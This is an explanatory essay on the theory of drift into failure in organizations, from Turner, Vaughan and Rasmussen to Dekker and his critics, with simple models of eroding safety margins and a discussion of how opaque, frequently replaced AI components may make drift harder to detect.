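# Drift into failure in complex sociotechnical systems, and what AI components change

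## What drift into failure means and where the idea came from

Drift into failure is the slow movement of an organization's normal practice toward an accident, through steps that each seem acceptable at the time. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea in work published between 2004 and 2011, drawing on research into industrial and transport disasters dating back to the 1970s. He focuses on the months or years of ordinary work before an accident, in which people saved a little time or money, saw no harm come of it, and carried on from there. Accident investigators usually look instead for a broken part or a person who acted recklessly.

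The idea of drift into failure tries to explain disasters that strike organizations with competent staff, working rules and outside oversight, often after years without serious trouble. Even a long inquiry may find nobody to blame. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 peacekeepers on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case, with virtually unlimited resources, and found no culprit. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, concluded in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that the people involved had behaved just as theory would predict.

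A sociotechnical system consists of people, organizations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. A hospital is one, and so is a ferry company together with the yard that built its ships and the inspectors who approve them. The system's safety margin is the distance between how people are operating it and the point at which it fails. Researchers in this tradition treat safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from interactions between the parts and is not present in any single part. For example, cars with sound brakes and sober drivers can still pile up on a good road if they follow one another too closely.

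Local rationality is the principle that a decision, even a wrong one, made sense to the people who made it, given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. As a rule of method, it means that an investigator who finds a decision baffling should suspect that they don't yet know all the circumstances.

### Incubation, interaction and normalization

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, added the idea that disasters develop over time. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he drew on the reports of public inquiries and found a common sequence. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions to match. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. A precipitating event then exposes them, and the disaster begins. After the rescue, the beliefs are revised.

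Turner also asked why people fail to act on the warnings. The retrospective *Barry Turner* lists reasons that include rigid beliefs, "decoy" problems that draw attention away from larger ones, disregard of complaints from outsiders, out-of-date precautions and a reluctance to fear the worst. Turner thought one person's error could rarely produce a disaster without time and the resources of a large organization.

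Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, studied how the structure of technology contributes to accidents. Most accidents in the risky systems he examined for *Normal Accidents* (1984) stemmed from one major failure that somebody could have prevented, but a substantial minority came from two or more small failures that interacted in a way nobody expected. Perrow held that these "system accidents" are inevitable, however good the safety devices, when the parts are also tightly coupled, so that trouble in one spreads before operators can step in. This is the clearest early statement of failure as an emergent property, but it is not yet a theory of drift, since a plant could suffer a system accident in its first week. The 1997 edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, adds the practical objection that complexity and coupling are hard to use in analysis and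 probably not independent. Perrow later wrote that only a few disasters would be system accidents, and that the vast majority would have organizational and ultimately sociocultural causes.

Diane Vaughan, another American sociologist, explained how a warning sign can lose its force even when people notice it. She began studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a likely example of organizational misconduct. The presidential commission had described managers at NASA, the US space agency, breaking internal rules under schedule pressure. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that, in the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own procedural documents and found that the managers had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and began to reconstruct how insiders had understood their decisions since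 1977.

Vaughan set out the concept of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It is the process by which people come to treat a departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture all contribute to it. The people involved do not see themselves as deviating because they compare their conduct with whatever they last accepted, while an outsider who arrives after the accident compares it with the original standard.

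Vaughan also considered how far local rationality holds outside NASA. The rival view treats managers as "amoral calculators", who break rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) reviewed the research on that view and found little direct support. In one set of seventeen case studies of misconduct by public bodies, the researcher found evidence of careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Vaughan accepted that calculated wrongdoing happens, citing the Ford Pinto case, in which company documents compared the cost of a redesign with a price for lives lost. Local rationality is therefore a sensible starting assumption for an inquiry, though investigators may find documents that disprove it.

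### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Neither incubation nor normalization explains why the small departures add up in one direction when they might as easily cancel out. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a reason in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), and his diagram has become the standard picture of drift.

Each point on a flat surface can represent one way for a group of people to do a job. The operating point represents how they work at present. Three boundaries enclose the surface. Beyond the first, the organization goes broke, and beyond the second, the work is more than people can bear. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance; beyond it, errors and accidents occur.

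The operating point moves constantly because no instruction covers every circumstance, so people vary their methods from day to day. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures, which he called gradients, act on them. Management pushes away from the economic boundary, toward lower cost, and staff move away from the workload boundary, toward less effort. People tend to keep the variations that save money or effort and drop the others. Since both pressures point away from boundaries that everyone can feel, the operating point is likely to migrate systematically toward the third boundary.

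A hospital case shows drift on a small scale. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, describe a surgical team that anesthetized a patient and then canceled the operation because the intensive care bed it was counting on had not come free. This was not rash by local standards, because the hospital was short of beds and it had become routine to start surgery expecting one to open up. Waiting for a bed would have been more cautious, but the routine kept operating rooms busy and presumably worked on most days.

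Nobody knows exactly where the third boundary lies. People rely on a perceived boundary, which may be some distance from the real one, and Cook and Rasmussen observe that only accidents give unambiguous information about its position. An organization therefore sets its own line on the safe side of the presumed boundary, leaving a margin, and treats crossing that line as a near miss. A painful and well-publicized accident usually moves the line inward in one step. During a long period without accidents, people occasionally cross it without consequence, and it gradually moves outward until regular work takes place in what used to be the margin.

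Layers of protection can make the danger harder to see. In a plant with several independent defenses, breaching one has no visible effect because the others still hold. How far each person can safely go then depends on whether people in other departments have maintained their defenses, which that person usually cannot observe. Rasmussen argued that the defenses are likely to degenerate together under sustained cost pressure.

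Rasmussen's main illustration was the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the causes covers vessel design, harbor design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. Decision makers in these areas were each trying to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. Together, their decisions created conditions in which a single ordinary act could trigger the accident. Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented that act, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

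Punishing rule-breakers will therefore do little to stop drift. People at work never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. After any accident, an investigator can easily find someone who departed from a procedure. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundaries visible and let people practice near them. Safety campaigns also help by counteracting the cost gradient, but only while they continue.

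The picture is persuasive, but the evidence behind it in 1997 was thin. Rasmussen relied heavily on accident reports, including those on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, which he read as showing a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident". Perrow had already pointed out that such material is weak because investigators examine systems that failed and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not. Nearly every organization is under pressure to save money and effort, and most do not suffer a disaster. The diagram doesn't show how fast the migration happens or how to tell in advance which organizations will cross the boundary. Eight years later, Cook and Rasmussen still found few research results on how operating points move in practice.

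### Practical drift and Dekker's synthesis

Snook explained the helicopter shootdown as practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Rasmussen emphasized pressure from cost and effort, while Snook looked at the fit between general rules and local tasks. Headquarters writes rules for the whole organization. A unit in the field adapts the ones that don't suit its work and eventually teaches newcomers the adapted version. According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, a secondary comparison of the theories, the danger comes when headquarters never learns of these adaptations. Planners, and presumably other units, then keep relying on rules that the unit no longer follows.

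Dekker combined these ideas and added complexity theory, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behavior that no part has alone. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), he describes five features of drift, including small steps and sensitivity to early conditions. His most consequential departure from Rasmussen and Snook is the claim that an organization can drift without anyone breaking a rule or feeling unusual pressure. This widens the theory considerably but makes it harder to test, because investigators can look for cost pressure or for gaps between practice and written procedure, and the drift Dekker describes may show neither. *Drifting into failure* (2014), a later paper he co-wrote, compared several schools of safety research by whether they could explain why safety margins erode and whether they could track the erosion over time.

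### AI components

An AI component is a machine-learning model, or an agent built on one, that does part of an organization's work. An agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions. An AI component differs from an ordinary machine part in three ways that matter for drift, though complicated software shares all three to some degree.

Engineers can calculate the load at which a steel bolt will shear and test a batch to confirm it. Aircraft designers can draw a flight envelope, with limits set by stall speed, top speed and maximum altitude. As Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* explains, the safety researcher David Woods extends the idea of an envelope to any system that can handle only a certain range of conditions. An AI model has an operating envelope too, but its behavior comes from training on large amounts of data, and its inner workings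 are so hard to interpret that nobody can determine the envelope's limits by inspecting the trained model. This makes the least certain of Rasmussen's three boundaries even less certain.

A supplier can also move the boundary of safe operation by retraining or replacing a model that a company rents, while the company's staff go on working exactly as before. Rasmussen was already worried about a milder form of this problem. He noted that technology changed faster than management did and that legislation lagged further behind, with regulators typically needing six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules.

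Finally, an AI component's tasks are loosely specified. Giving a valve a new job takes a redesign, but someone can give a language model a new job by typing a sentence. Delegation, meaning handing a task or decision to an AI component, can therefore expand in steps too small to prompt a review.

The closest precedent in the early literature is Cook and Rasmussen's warning about information technology in hospitals. Its supporters expected it to push the accident boundary outward, leaving more room for safe work. Cook and Rasmussen replied that the hospital's accepted limit might creep outward too and use up the gain. They added that computer systems tie departments more closely together, so the operating point may jump further when something goes wrong. They were reasoning from the boundary model, with one brief reference to bar-coded medication as support, and AI components could turn out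 differently. An organization can test an AI model on thousands of cases and record all its output, which it could hardly do with a ward nurse. Used well, such records might make the boundary more visible, as Rasmussen wanted.

The question is which features of drift grow stronger when an organization depends on components that it cannot inspect and that change often. Evidence must show that practice moved by small steps, that the steps looked acceptable to the people who took them, and that they reduced the safety margin. It must also show that the AI component made the movement faster or harder to notice than an ordinary component would have. A disaster involving an AI component is not enough by itself, and neither is a change in practice. People must adapt in order to work at all, and Rasmussen thought that operating close to a known boundary could be safer than keeping a wide margin that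 erodes unpredictably. An organization that gives a component more work because tests have shown where it fails may be learning. If its only reason is that nothing has gone wrong so far, it is in the position that Vaughan described at NASA.

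## Dekker's five features and the argument from complexity

Dekker proposes five features that together may characterize drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitive dependence on early conditions, unruly technology, and the contribution of the protective structure. His shortest full statement of them is a 2013 book chapter, *Drifting into failure*, which has the same title as the co-written 2014 paper. The features overlap, and Dekker does not say whether a case of drift must show all five or how much each contributes.

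### The five features

Every organization, even a monopoly, has limited money, customers and qualified staff, and most have rivals competing for them. People therefore constantly trade safety against output, mostly in decisions too small for anyone to think of as a trade. Nobody coordinates these decisions, but they tend to favor output because everyone faces the same shortages. The organization thus acquires what Dekker calls a joint preference for production.

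Scarcity does more harm because people can't easily see how much each saving reduces safety. A crew knows the same day that it arrived early, but it is much harder to measure how much safety the crew gave up to do so, and if the aircraft landed without trouble, the decision looks safe. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, an early paper on aviation, calls this a feedback imbalance. If a shortcut raises the chance of an accident from one in 100,000 flights to one in 10,000, an airline that takes it still has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 flights without an accident, compared with 99 percent without the shortcut. A thousand safe flights are therefore almost no evidence that the shortcut is harmless, yet the airline has saved money on each one. Dekker quotes the writer William Langewiesche's correction of Murphy's law, that "everything that can go wrong usually goes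 right", after which people draw the wrong conclusion.

Each small step that succeeds becomes the starting point for the next. Managers who would refuse to stretch a maintenance interval severalfold at once may agree to stretch it a little at a time, as Alaska Airlines did before a fatal crash in 2000. Small steps also weaken incident reporting, because staff report what looks abnormal, and an omission that would have counted as an incident ten years ago may now comply with the official schedule. Dekker concludes that in very safe industries accidents follow from normal work, without a series of reported incidents beforehand.

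*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) illustrates sensitive dependence with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank had struck it. NASA had many problems to clear between flights, and it gradually reclassified foam strikes from flight safety risks to maintenance issues, which needed simpler paperwork and let the shuttle fly again sooner. This was one of tens of thousands of similar decisions. In mathematics, though, sensitive dependence means that tiny early differences grow until two histories no longer resemble each other. The reclassification contributed to the accident more directly, by reducing the scrutiny that a known hazard received. That looks more like path dependence, in which an early choice makes some later options easier or harder.

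The British sociologist Brian Wynne introduced the phrase "unruly technology" in a 1988 article. Wynne argued that the experts who run hazardous technology face much more ambiguity than the public imagines and have to rely on judgment. The public, he wrote, thinks that experts follow clear rules and that accidents happen when someone breaks one. Dekker quotes his conclusion: "Practices do not follow rules, rather, rules follow evolving practices." Dekker broadens the idea to cover any technology whose behavior in use stays uncertain, even when engineers can model each part exhaustively on its own. Such technology is never finished, and an organization that declares it operational is responding mainly to its own deadlines and politics. An AI component fits this definition poorly, because its makers cannot exhaustively model even the component itself.

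Dekker thinks the protective structure, the regulators, boards and safety committees whose job is to keep the operation safe, can help cause drift. These bodies have tight budgets and conflicting goals of their own, and their idea of acceptable risk may come to overlap with the operator's. Each extra committee also adds people who have to interpret weak warnings and may play them down or wait for more data. Above all, once a regulator approves a small departure from a rule, that departure becomes the new rule, and the operator's next request starts from there.

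### From ignorant parts to an emergent result

Dekker presents these features as expected in a complex system. He takes his description of such systems from *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998), by the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers. A jet airliner in a hangar is complicated but not complex in this sense. It has a huge number of parts, but engineers can take it apart, describe it and put it back together. It becomes part of a complex system when tired crews with different languages and training fly it under uneven regulation.

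Cilliers's complex systems are open, which means that money, law and politics act on them from outside and an analyst can find no natural boundary. Dekker and colleagues illustrate this with Singapore Airlines flight SQ006, whose crew tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei in 2000. One critical taxiway light had burnt out. International airport design rules did not bind Taiwan because it was outside the United Nations, for reasons that go back to the Chinese civil war. An investigator cannot tell from the theory where to stop tracing such influences, and Dekker accepts that the choice of boundary depends on the question one is asking.

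The parts of a complex system respond to whatever information reaches them, and none of them knows what its actions do to the whole. Cilliers argues, almost as a matter of logic, that a part that knew all the effects of its actions would have to contain the complexity of the entire system. Complex systems also have a history, so what people do today depends on what they did before. The interactions between parts are non-linear, so a small change can have a large effect, especially where feedback loops multiply it.

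Pressure from outside leads people to make many local adjustments, and nobody can see their joint effect. Each adjustment starts from the result of earlier ones, and a few have disproportionately large consequences. Drift is therefore emergent, in the sense that an organization can move a long way toward failure without any person or department taking it there. An inspector who examined the departments one by one might miss the movement entirely.

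These premises explain how a system can move a long way unnoticed, but not why it should move toward danger. A system with all of Cilliers's properties could just as well become safer, and Dekker's chapter has a section called "Drifting into success". The direction comes from scarcity and the feedback imbalance, which have much the same effect as Rasmussen's gradients. Neither depends on complexity theory, so a workshop with one owner and three machines could drift for the same reasons.

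### The Gaussian copula

Dekker's main example in the 2013 chapter comes from finance. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a security that pays investors out of a pool of debts, such as mortgages or corporate bonds. Issuers divide it into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the highest loses money only after all the others have gone, so the top tranche is safe unless a great many borrowers default together. Its value therefore depends on how closely defaults are related. The Gaussian copula is a formula for estimating this, and David Li published the version that Dekker discusses in 2000. Slightly simplified, it is:

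Pr(A and B both default within a year) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p_A), Φ⁻¹(p_B), γ)

Here p_A and p_B are the separate probabilities that A and B will default within the year. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each into a point on the standard bell curve, Φ₂ gives the joint probability for two such curves, and γ is the correlation between them. If A and B each have a 5 percent chance of default, their joint probability is 0.25 percent when γ is 0, about 0.7 percent when γ is 0.3, and 5 percent when γ is 1. The joint probability can therefore vary twentyfold depending on γ, which is very hard to estimate.

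In Dekker's account, the formula was elegant and worked well in isolation, and the danger came from the incentives and habits that developed around it. Banks earned fees on the volume of loans they packaged and kept little of the risk. Investors, rating agencies and regulators each adopted the formula because the others had. Anyone with a correlation figure could stop examining the underlying mortgages. Then house prices stopped rising, and defaults that had seemed only loosely connected happened at the same time. The story was already popular when Dekker told it. In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) had described the formula as instrumental in the losses and said that people largely ignored warnings about its limitations.

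The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears studied the formula's history through documents and 114 interviews with people in the markets, and their findings change the example considerably. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) explains that the Gaussian copula is a family of models. Oldrich Vasicek developed the first of them in finance, before Li borrowed the idea of a copula function from actuarial science. Specialists also did not think the formula was sound in isolation. A companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013), drew on eight interviews with modelers from before the crisis. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the formula, and four of those were critical. In theory a pool of debts should have had a single correlation, but to match market prices modelers always had to enter a higher figure for the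 top tranche than for the middle ones. One modeler described the formula as an elaborate interpolation rather than a model.

Modelers kept using the formula because everyone else did. J.P. Morgan, whose staff had developed the standard version, adopted it internally only about a year later, after the rest of the market had. Using the standard model also let a trader book the expected profit on a ten-year deal on the first day, and collect a bonus on it. This is a clear case of the feedback imbalance Dekker describes, because the risk continued for ten years after the profit was booked.

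The damage took a narrower path than Dekker describes. Banks' derivatives departments, where the critical modelers worked, lost money but not enough to sink a global bank. MacKenzie and Spears trace the ruinous losses, including $34 billion at Citigroup and $33 billion at the insurer AIG, to CDOs made from mortgage-backed securities. At the rating agencies, one group rated the mortgage securities, then a second group, more used to corporate debt, rated the CDOs that contained them. The second group had little data on the correlation between defaults on mortgage securities. At Standard & Poor's, it assumed 0.3 for securities from the same sector, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. This let issuers package mediocre mortgage securities into CDOs with very large top-rated tranches, and many did. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) likewise offers anecdotal evidence that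 the agencies relied too much on models that did not allow for simultaneous defaults across the whole economy.

The corrected story fits the theory better than Dekker's version in one respect, because two groups each did their usual work, a modest adaptation of an existing method looked reasonable, and the danger lay in how the two jobs fitted together. But it fits worse in that many people knew the model was flawed, and an investigator can point to a particular bad assumption in a particular office.

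### What "emergent" adds to "many causes"

Most safety researchers already accept that accidents have many causes. In the best-known model, the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an organization's defenses are slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in them line up. Each hole is a defect that somebody could in principle find by inspecting that slice. If a danger is emergent, all the slices might pass inspection because the problem would be in how they relate. For instance, one group might rely on an assumption about another group's work that no longer holds. More thorough audits of each department would help find the defects Reason describes, but would do little about the emergent dangers that concern Dekker.

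Dekker and colleagues go further and say that nobody can predict such accidents from the parts. The engineer Nancy Leveson rejects this. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) mainly criticizes another safety theorist, Erik Hollnagel, but in an appendix she argues that complexity theory is a poor basis for safety work. She thinks it suits natural systems such as the weather, whose design nobody knows. People design engineered systems and many social ones, including aviation regulation and a company's management structure. These designed systems have emergent properties, but engineers can usually predict them because the design is known.

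Leveson is right that emergent properties can be foreseeable. Traffic engineers can work out how closely cars may safely follow one another at a given speed, although a safe distance isn't a property of any single car. But Leveson's argument assumes that people still know the design, and Dekker is concerned with organizations whose practice has changed since anyone last described it. Dekker's argument still supports a modest but practical claim that some dangers are visible only to a person who looks at several parts together and follows them over time.

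### Objections

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has attacked the contrast with Newton on which Dekker builds much of his case. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defends the Swiss cheese model against Dekker's later book *Safety Differently*. He does not address the theory of drift directly, but it relies on the same contrast. Dekker argues that Newton's third law leads people to expect large effects to have equally large causes. Hopkins replies that the law does not imply this. Newtonian physics allows trivial causes to produce disasters. When a finger presses a trigger, the trigger presses back with equal force, but this has no bearing on how much harm the bullet does.

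Hopkins also objects to Dekker's argument that retrospective analysis is of limited value because nobody can know enough about a complex system to predict its future. Hopkins distinguishes sufficient causes, which guarantee their effects and so would allow prediction, from necessary causes, without which the accident would not have happened. Investigators look for necessary causes, preferably ones that somebody has the power to change, and hindsight helps them do this.

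Dekker has no good answer on the physics, but the theory of drift does not need one. He can still criticize how investigators behave. Dekker and colleagues cite an analysis of investigated US aviation accidents between 1999 and 2006, in which 96 percent of the findings put much of the blame on the flight crew. One reply to the point about necessary causes is that perhaps no single step in a long series of small steps is necessary, because the same pressure would have produced another in its place. Rasmussen thought this about the last act before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Investigators who look for the one step that made the difference may then find none. But the pressure itself can pass Hopkins's test, and so can the lack of any measurement that would have revealed the shrinking margin. Investigators can use Hopkins's method on drift if they apply it to the conditions that kept producing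 the steps.

Stoop's *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls drift "a mystifying construct" that disregards democratic participation, principles of engineering design and the economic motives for optimization. Stoop takes an explanation by drift to mean that an operator or manager violated some predefined standard of rational decision making, but Dekker holds that people can drift while following every rule. The charge of mystification is harder to dismiss. The word "drift" suggests that nobody is steering, but in an organization people propose and approve each step. Some people benefit, while others, often passengers or patients, bear the risk without having a say. A good account of drift can answer this objection by identifying the decisions and establishing what each person knew. If documents showed that managers had understood the loss of safety margin and accepted it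 for the money, drift would be the wrong explanation.

The word "drift" implies movement away from a fixed point. If Wynne is right, that point cannot be the written rule, because the rule changes along with practice. The original design standard may have been stricter than necessary, in which case relaxing it was sensible. The best candidate is the safety margin. The amount of thread left on a worn screw is a physical fact, whatever the rules allow, and so is how much more can wear away before the screw fails. But where nobody can measure the margin, people may be unable to tell drift from improvement, and an organization is often in that position with an AI component whose limits it does not know.

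A broader complaint is that researchers rarely test theories of this kind. Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, write that safety theorists "seldom refine their elaborate and eloquent theories into genuinely testable models". They adopt the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard that a research program makes progress when its new theories make predictions that neither rival theories nor common sense would, and some of those predictions come true. They find several well-known programs stagnant by this standard, including Perrow's normal accidents. They mention drift only in passing, but the same criticism fits it, because Dekker has mostly applied it to accidents that had already happened. A blog post, *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, argues that a case study of the 2010 Pike River coal mine disaster uncritically accepted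 Dekker's idea and then made the event fit it.

Dekker has made matters worse by denying that there is one true account of an accident. Dekker and colleagues write that complexity offers no procedure for deciding which narrative is correct. They maintain that some descriptions are better than others, but their ranking depends on the audience's goals. It is hard to see how evidence could then favor drift over a rival explanation.

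A defender would do better to give up that position and test the theory's existing predictions. Researchers could follow a measurable margin for years in organizations that are under steady cost pressure and have had no recent accident. Dekker would be wrong about the direction of drift if the margin grew as often as it shrank, and wrong about small steps if it shrank mainly through a few large cuts that people openly debated. Researchers could also compare organizations that suffered a disaster with similar ones that did not. If standards had slipped just as far in the second group, drift would be common in working life and would do little to explain disasters. Dekker's most distinctive prediction is that incident reports have little value as forecasts in very safe industries, although many safety managers collect them in the belief that minor events warn of major ones. A strong link between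 reported incidents and later accidents in those industries would count against him. Rae and colleagues would probably welcome such studies, since they want researchers to observe ordinary work and use accidents only to form preliminary theories.

### Regulators and co-evolvers

Dekker's boldest practical conclusion is that "Complex systems cannot in principle be regulated." He takes regulating to mean holding certain quantities at set values, which requires a complete description of how the system should work. A complex system can't be completely described, and it will have changed by the time anyone has written down any description. Regulators who find a gap between rules and practice typically press for compliance, even though the rules may be out of date.

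Dekker wants to replace the regulator with a "co-evolver/counter-evolver". This body would need what cyberneticists call requisite variety, a range of knowledge and responses wide enough to match the system it deals with. It would co-evolve by learning as the operator learns, and counter-evolve by working out where else each of the operator's small steps might lead. Its oversight would cover how connected the parts of the organization are, how much its people's views differ and how fast they learn. Dekker also advises managers to bring in people from other workplaces who are not yet used to the local habits. He sees an advantage in small steps because people defend them less fiercely than major decisions and can reverse them more easily.

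The claim about regulation is false as it stands. A person can control one quantity without a complete description of everything that affects it. A thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling the weather, and a financial authority can make banks hold more capital without knowing how the next crisis will start. Leveson counts commercial aviation, whose approach includes regulation and licensing, among the industries most successful at preventing accidents. Dekker's early paper borrowed Leveson's description of drift as the gradual erosion of safety constraints, which makes sense only if constraints can sometimes hold. In an article on complexity and Alaska Airlines flight 261, Dekker (2011) wrote more cautiously that efforts to control or regulate complexity are unpredictable. Cooper (2024), in *Rule-6 tames complexity*, objects to a fatalistic view in workplace safety that accidents emerge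 from complex systems and nobody can prevent them, but Dekker expressly denies in his chapter that failure is inevitable.

A weaker claim survives, which is that fixed rules go out of date and an inspector who checks compliance with the current rule will not notice that the rule has changed. Dekker proposes the co-evolver in response to this problem but only sketches it. He names no organization that works this way and does not explain what the co-evolver could do if the operator ignored it. Its staff would need expertise as varied as the operator's, which is expensive. They would also have to work closely with the operator for years and might come to share its view of risk, which is the failing Dekker finds in existing protective structures.

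A regulator could adopt the useful part of the proposal and still keep limits that it can enforce. When an operator asked for a change, the regulator would require it to report the total movement since the original standard and provide evidence of the remaining margin. The regulator would also consider what would happen if it granted the next five requests. It could do this without a theory of the whole system, but only if changes came slowly enough for someone to review them. A supplier may replace a rented AI model faster than that.

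## Formal models of small steps and early choices

Rasmussen drew his boundaries without equations, so his diagram doesn't show whether the pressures he describes would carry an organization to the edge. Modelers have since tried to find out, mostly with system dynamics, which treats an organization as a set of quantities that affect one another through feedback loops. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, describe three building blocks. A reinforcing loop amplifies any change that enters it, slowly at first, so people may not notice the growth until it is hard to stop. A balancing loop pulls a quantity back toward a target. A delay separates an action from its effect, as when a helmsman turns the rudder, sees no response, turns it further and ends up heading for the opposite bank.

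### Two limits that move

J. B. Morrison and R. L. Wears published a simulation of Rasmussen's diagram in 2021. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes and extends it. Morrison and Wears reduced the diagram's flat surface to a vertical line on which higher means safer but less efficient. An efficiency boundary at the top stands for both cost and workload. The accident boundary is at the bottom, and the organization's safety line is a little above it. Efficiency pressure pushes the operating point down, and safety pressure pushes it back up as it nears the safety line.

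These two pressures form balancing loops, which alone would keep the operating point at a roughly steady height. The drift comes from two reinforcing loops. In the first, when a dip below the safety line does no harm, managers come to accept a lower line, as Cook and Rasmussen described. The pressure to be careful jumps briefly, then eases. In the second, a period of cheap work without an accident changes what managers regard as efficient, so the upper boundary comes down too and pushes the operating point down harder.

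Suppose, with invented figures, that accidents happen at 0 and the organization has set its line at 20. Each time it dips below the line without an accident, the line moves a quarter of the way toward the lowest point reached. A dip to 16 lowers the line to 19, and a later dip to 15 lowers it to 18, though no manager proposed the change. In Morrison and Wears's simulations, an organization under pressure to perform better can end up habitually working at the edge of its margin in this way.

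Nizar and colleagues adapted the model to shipping companies, where crews at sea take shortcuts that managers ashore may not hear about. They ran it 100 times with managers who saw only part of the crew's departures from normal work, and 100 times with managers who saw all of them. Over ten simulated years, the poorly informed companies averaged 8.6 accidents and the well-informed ones 5.0. The modelers chose the quantities on theoretical grounds and gave them no real units, so the counts are not forecasts, but the comparison supports Snook's worry about adaptations that headquarters never learns of. Managers who don't know how much work their staff have handed to an AI model would be in a similar position.

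In *Organizational Accidents*, Goh, Love and colleagues (2012) added people's perception of risk. Their causal model links production pressure, how much risk people tolerate, the safety margin they think they have and the effort they put into protection. They applied it to a fatal rock fall in Tasmania and found that a strong focus on production could start a vicious cycle in which people became steadily worse at perceiving risk. They also found that putting more effort into protection could weaken it.

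Marais and Leveson recount an accident that shows one way this can happen. Engineers on a US Air Force system installed a second relief valve in case the first one failed. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and its indicator lights came on, but they showed only that power had reached the valve, which had stayed shut. Thinking the first valve was open, the operator left the second one closed, and the system exploded. Because they trusted the backup, the engineers had thought they did not need to examine the wiring.

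Written rules can also become less effective while everyone still follows them. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, built a simulation with separate variables for how closely staff follow the rules and how good the rules are. Their results confirm that it is dangerous to rely on "single loop" learning, in which managers respond to an incident by enforcing existing rules without asking whether those rules still work. A company that replaces an AI model but keeps the checking procedure written for the old one could be less protected even if staff follow the procedure perfectly.

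### What a clean record is worth

All these models assume that people become less careful when nothing goes wrong. A clean record is weak evidence that a single shortcut is safe, and it remains weak evidence of safety as shortcuts accumulate.

Suppose an operation fails once in 100,000 times. Managers relax a precaution in small steps, and each step raises the failure rate by half. They are prudent enough to wait for 1,000 operations without a failure before approving the next step. If p is the failure rate at a given stage, the chance that all 1,000 operations succeed is (1 − p)^1000, which for small p is close to e^(−1000p). Multiplying the chances for successive stages gives the following:

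| Stage | Failures per 100,000 operations | Chance that every stage so far was clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 95% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 88% |
| 6 | 7.6 | 81% |

After six stages, the managers have an 81 percent chance of having had no failures, even though the operation has become 7.6 times as dangerous. If they had never relaxed anything, that chance would have been 94 percent over the same 6,000 operations. These figures are so close that a clean record is only weak evidence against drift. An observer who initially thought drift and no drift equally likely should put the chance of no drift at only 54 percent after 6,000 operations without a failure. At least one failure becomes more likely than not only if the managers continue to the ninth stage, when the failure rate is almost 26 times the original.

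The statistical rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean operations therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, or 300 in 100,000. That limit is about 40 times the actual rate at stage six. The managers would need about 300,000 clean operations, all under the relaxed conditions, to show with the same confidence that the rate was still no higher than 1 in 100,000.

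The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials and that future work resembles past work. Frequent changes to an AI component can violate both assumptions. If a company handles 1,000 cases a month and its supplier replaces the model every month, no version handles enough cases to rule out a failure rate of 0.3 percent. The company can pool results from different months only by assuming that the versions behave alike, which is what it needs to find out.

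The calculation is less discouraging when failures are common or have visible warning signs. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of cases will make about ten in 1,000 cases, and someone who checks the output will find them. Engineers can also measure wear on a metal part long before it breaks. A clean record is most misleading when the failure is rare and reviewers look only for the failure itself.

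### Chaos and path dependence

Sensitive dependence, which Dekker takes from chaos theory, has a simple mathematical form. While the gap between two histories is still small, it grows roughly as

d(t) = d(0)e^(kt)

where d(0) is the initial gap, t is time and k is a positive growth rate. If the gap doubles every month, a difference of one part in a million becomes as large as the original unit in 20 months. Nobody could have measured the difference at the start, so nobody could have predicted the outcome. Even so, the early difference may not matter in the long run. Two simulations of the weather that start a hair apart soon disagree about which days are wet, but over a century they usually produce the same climate.

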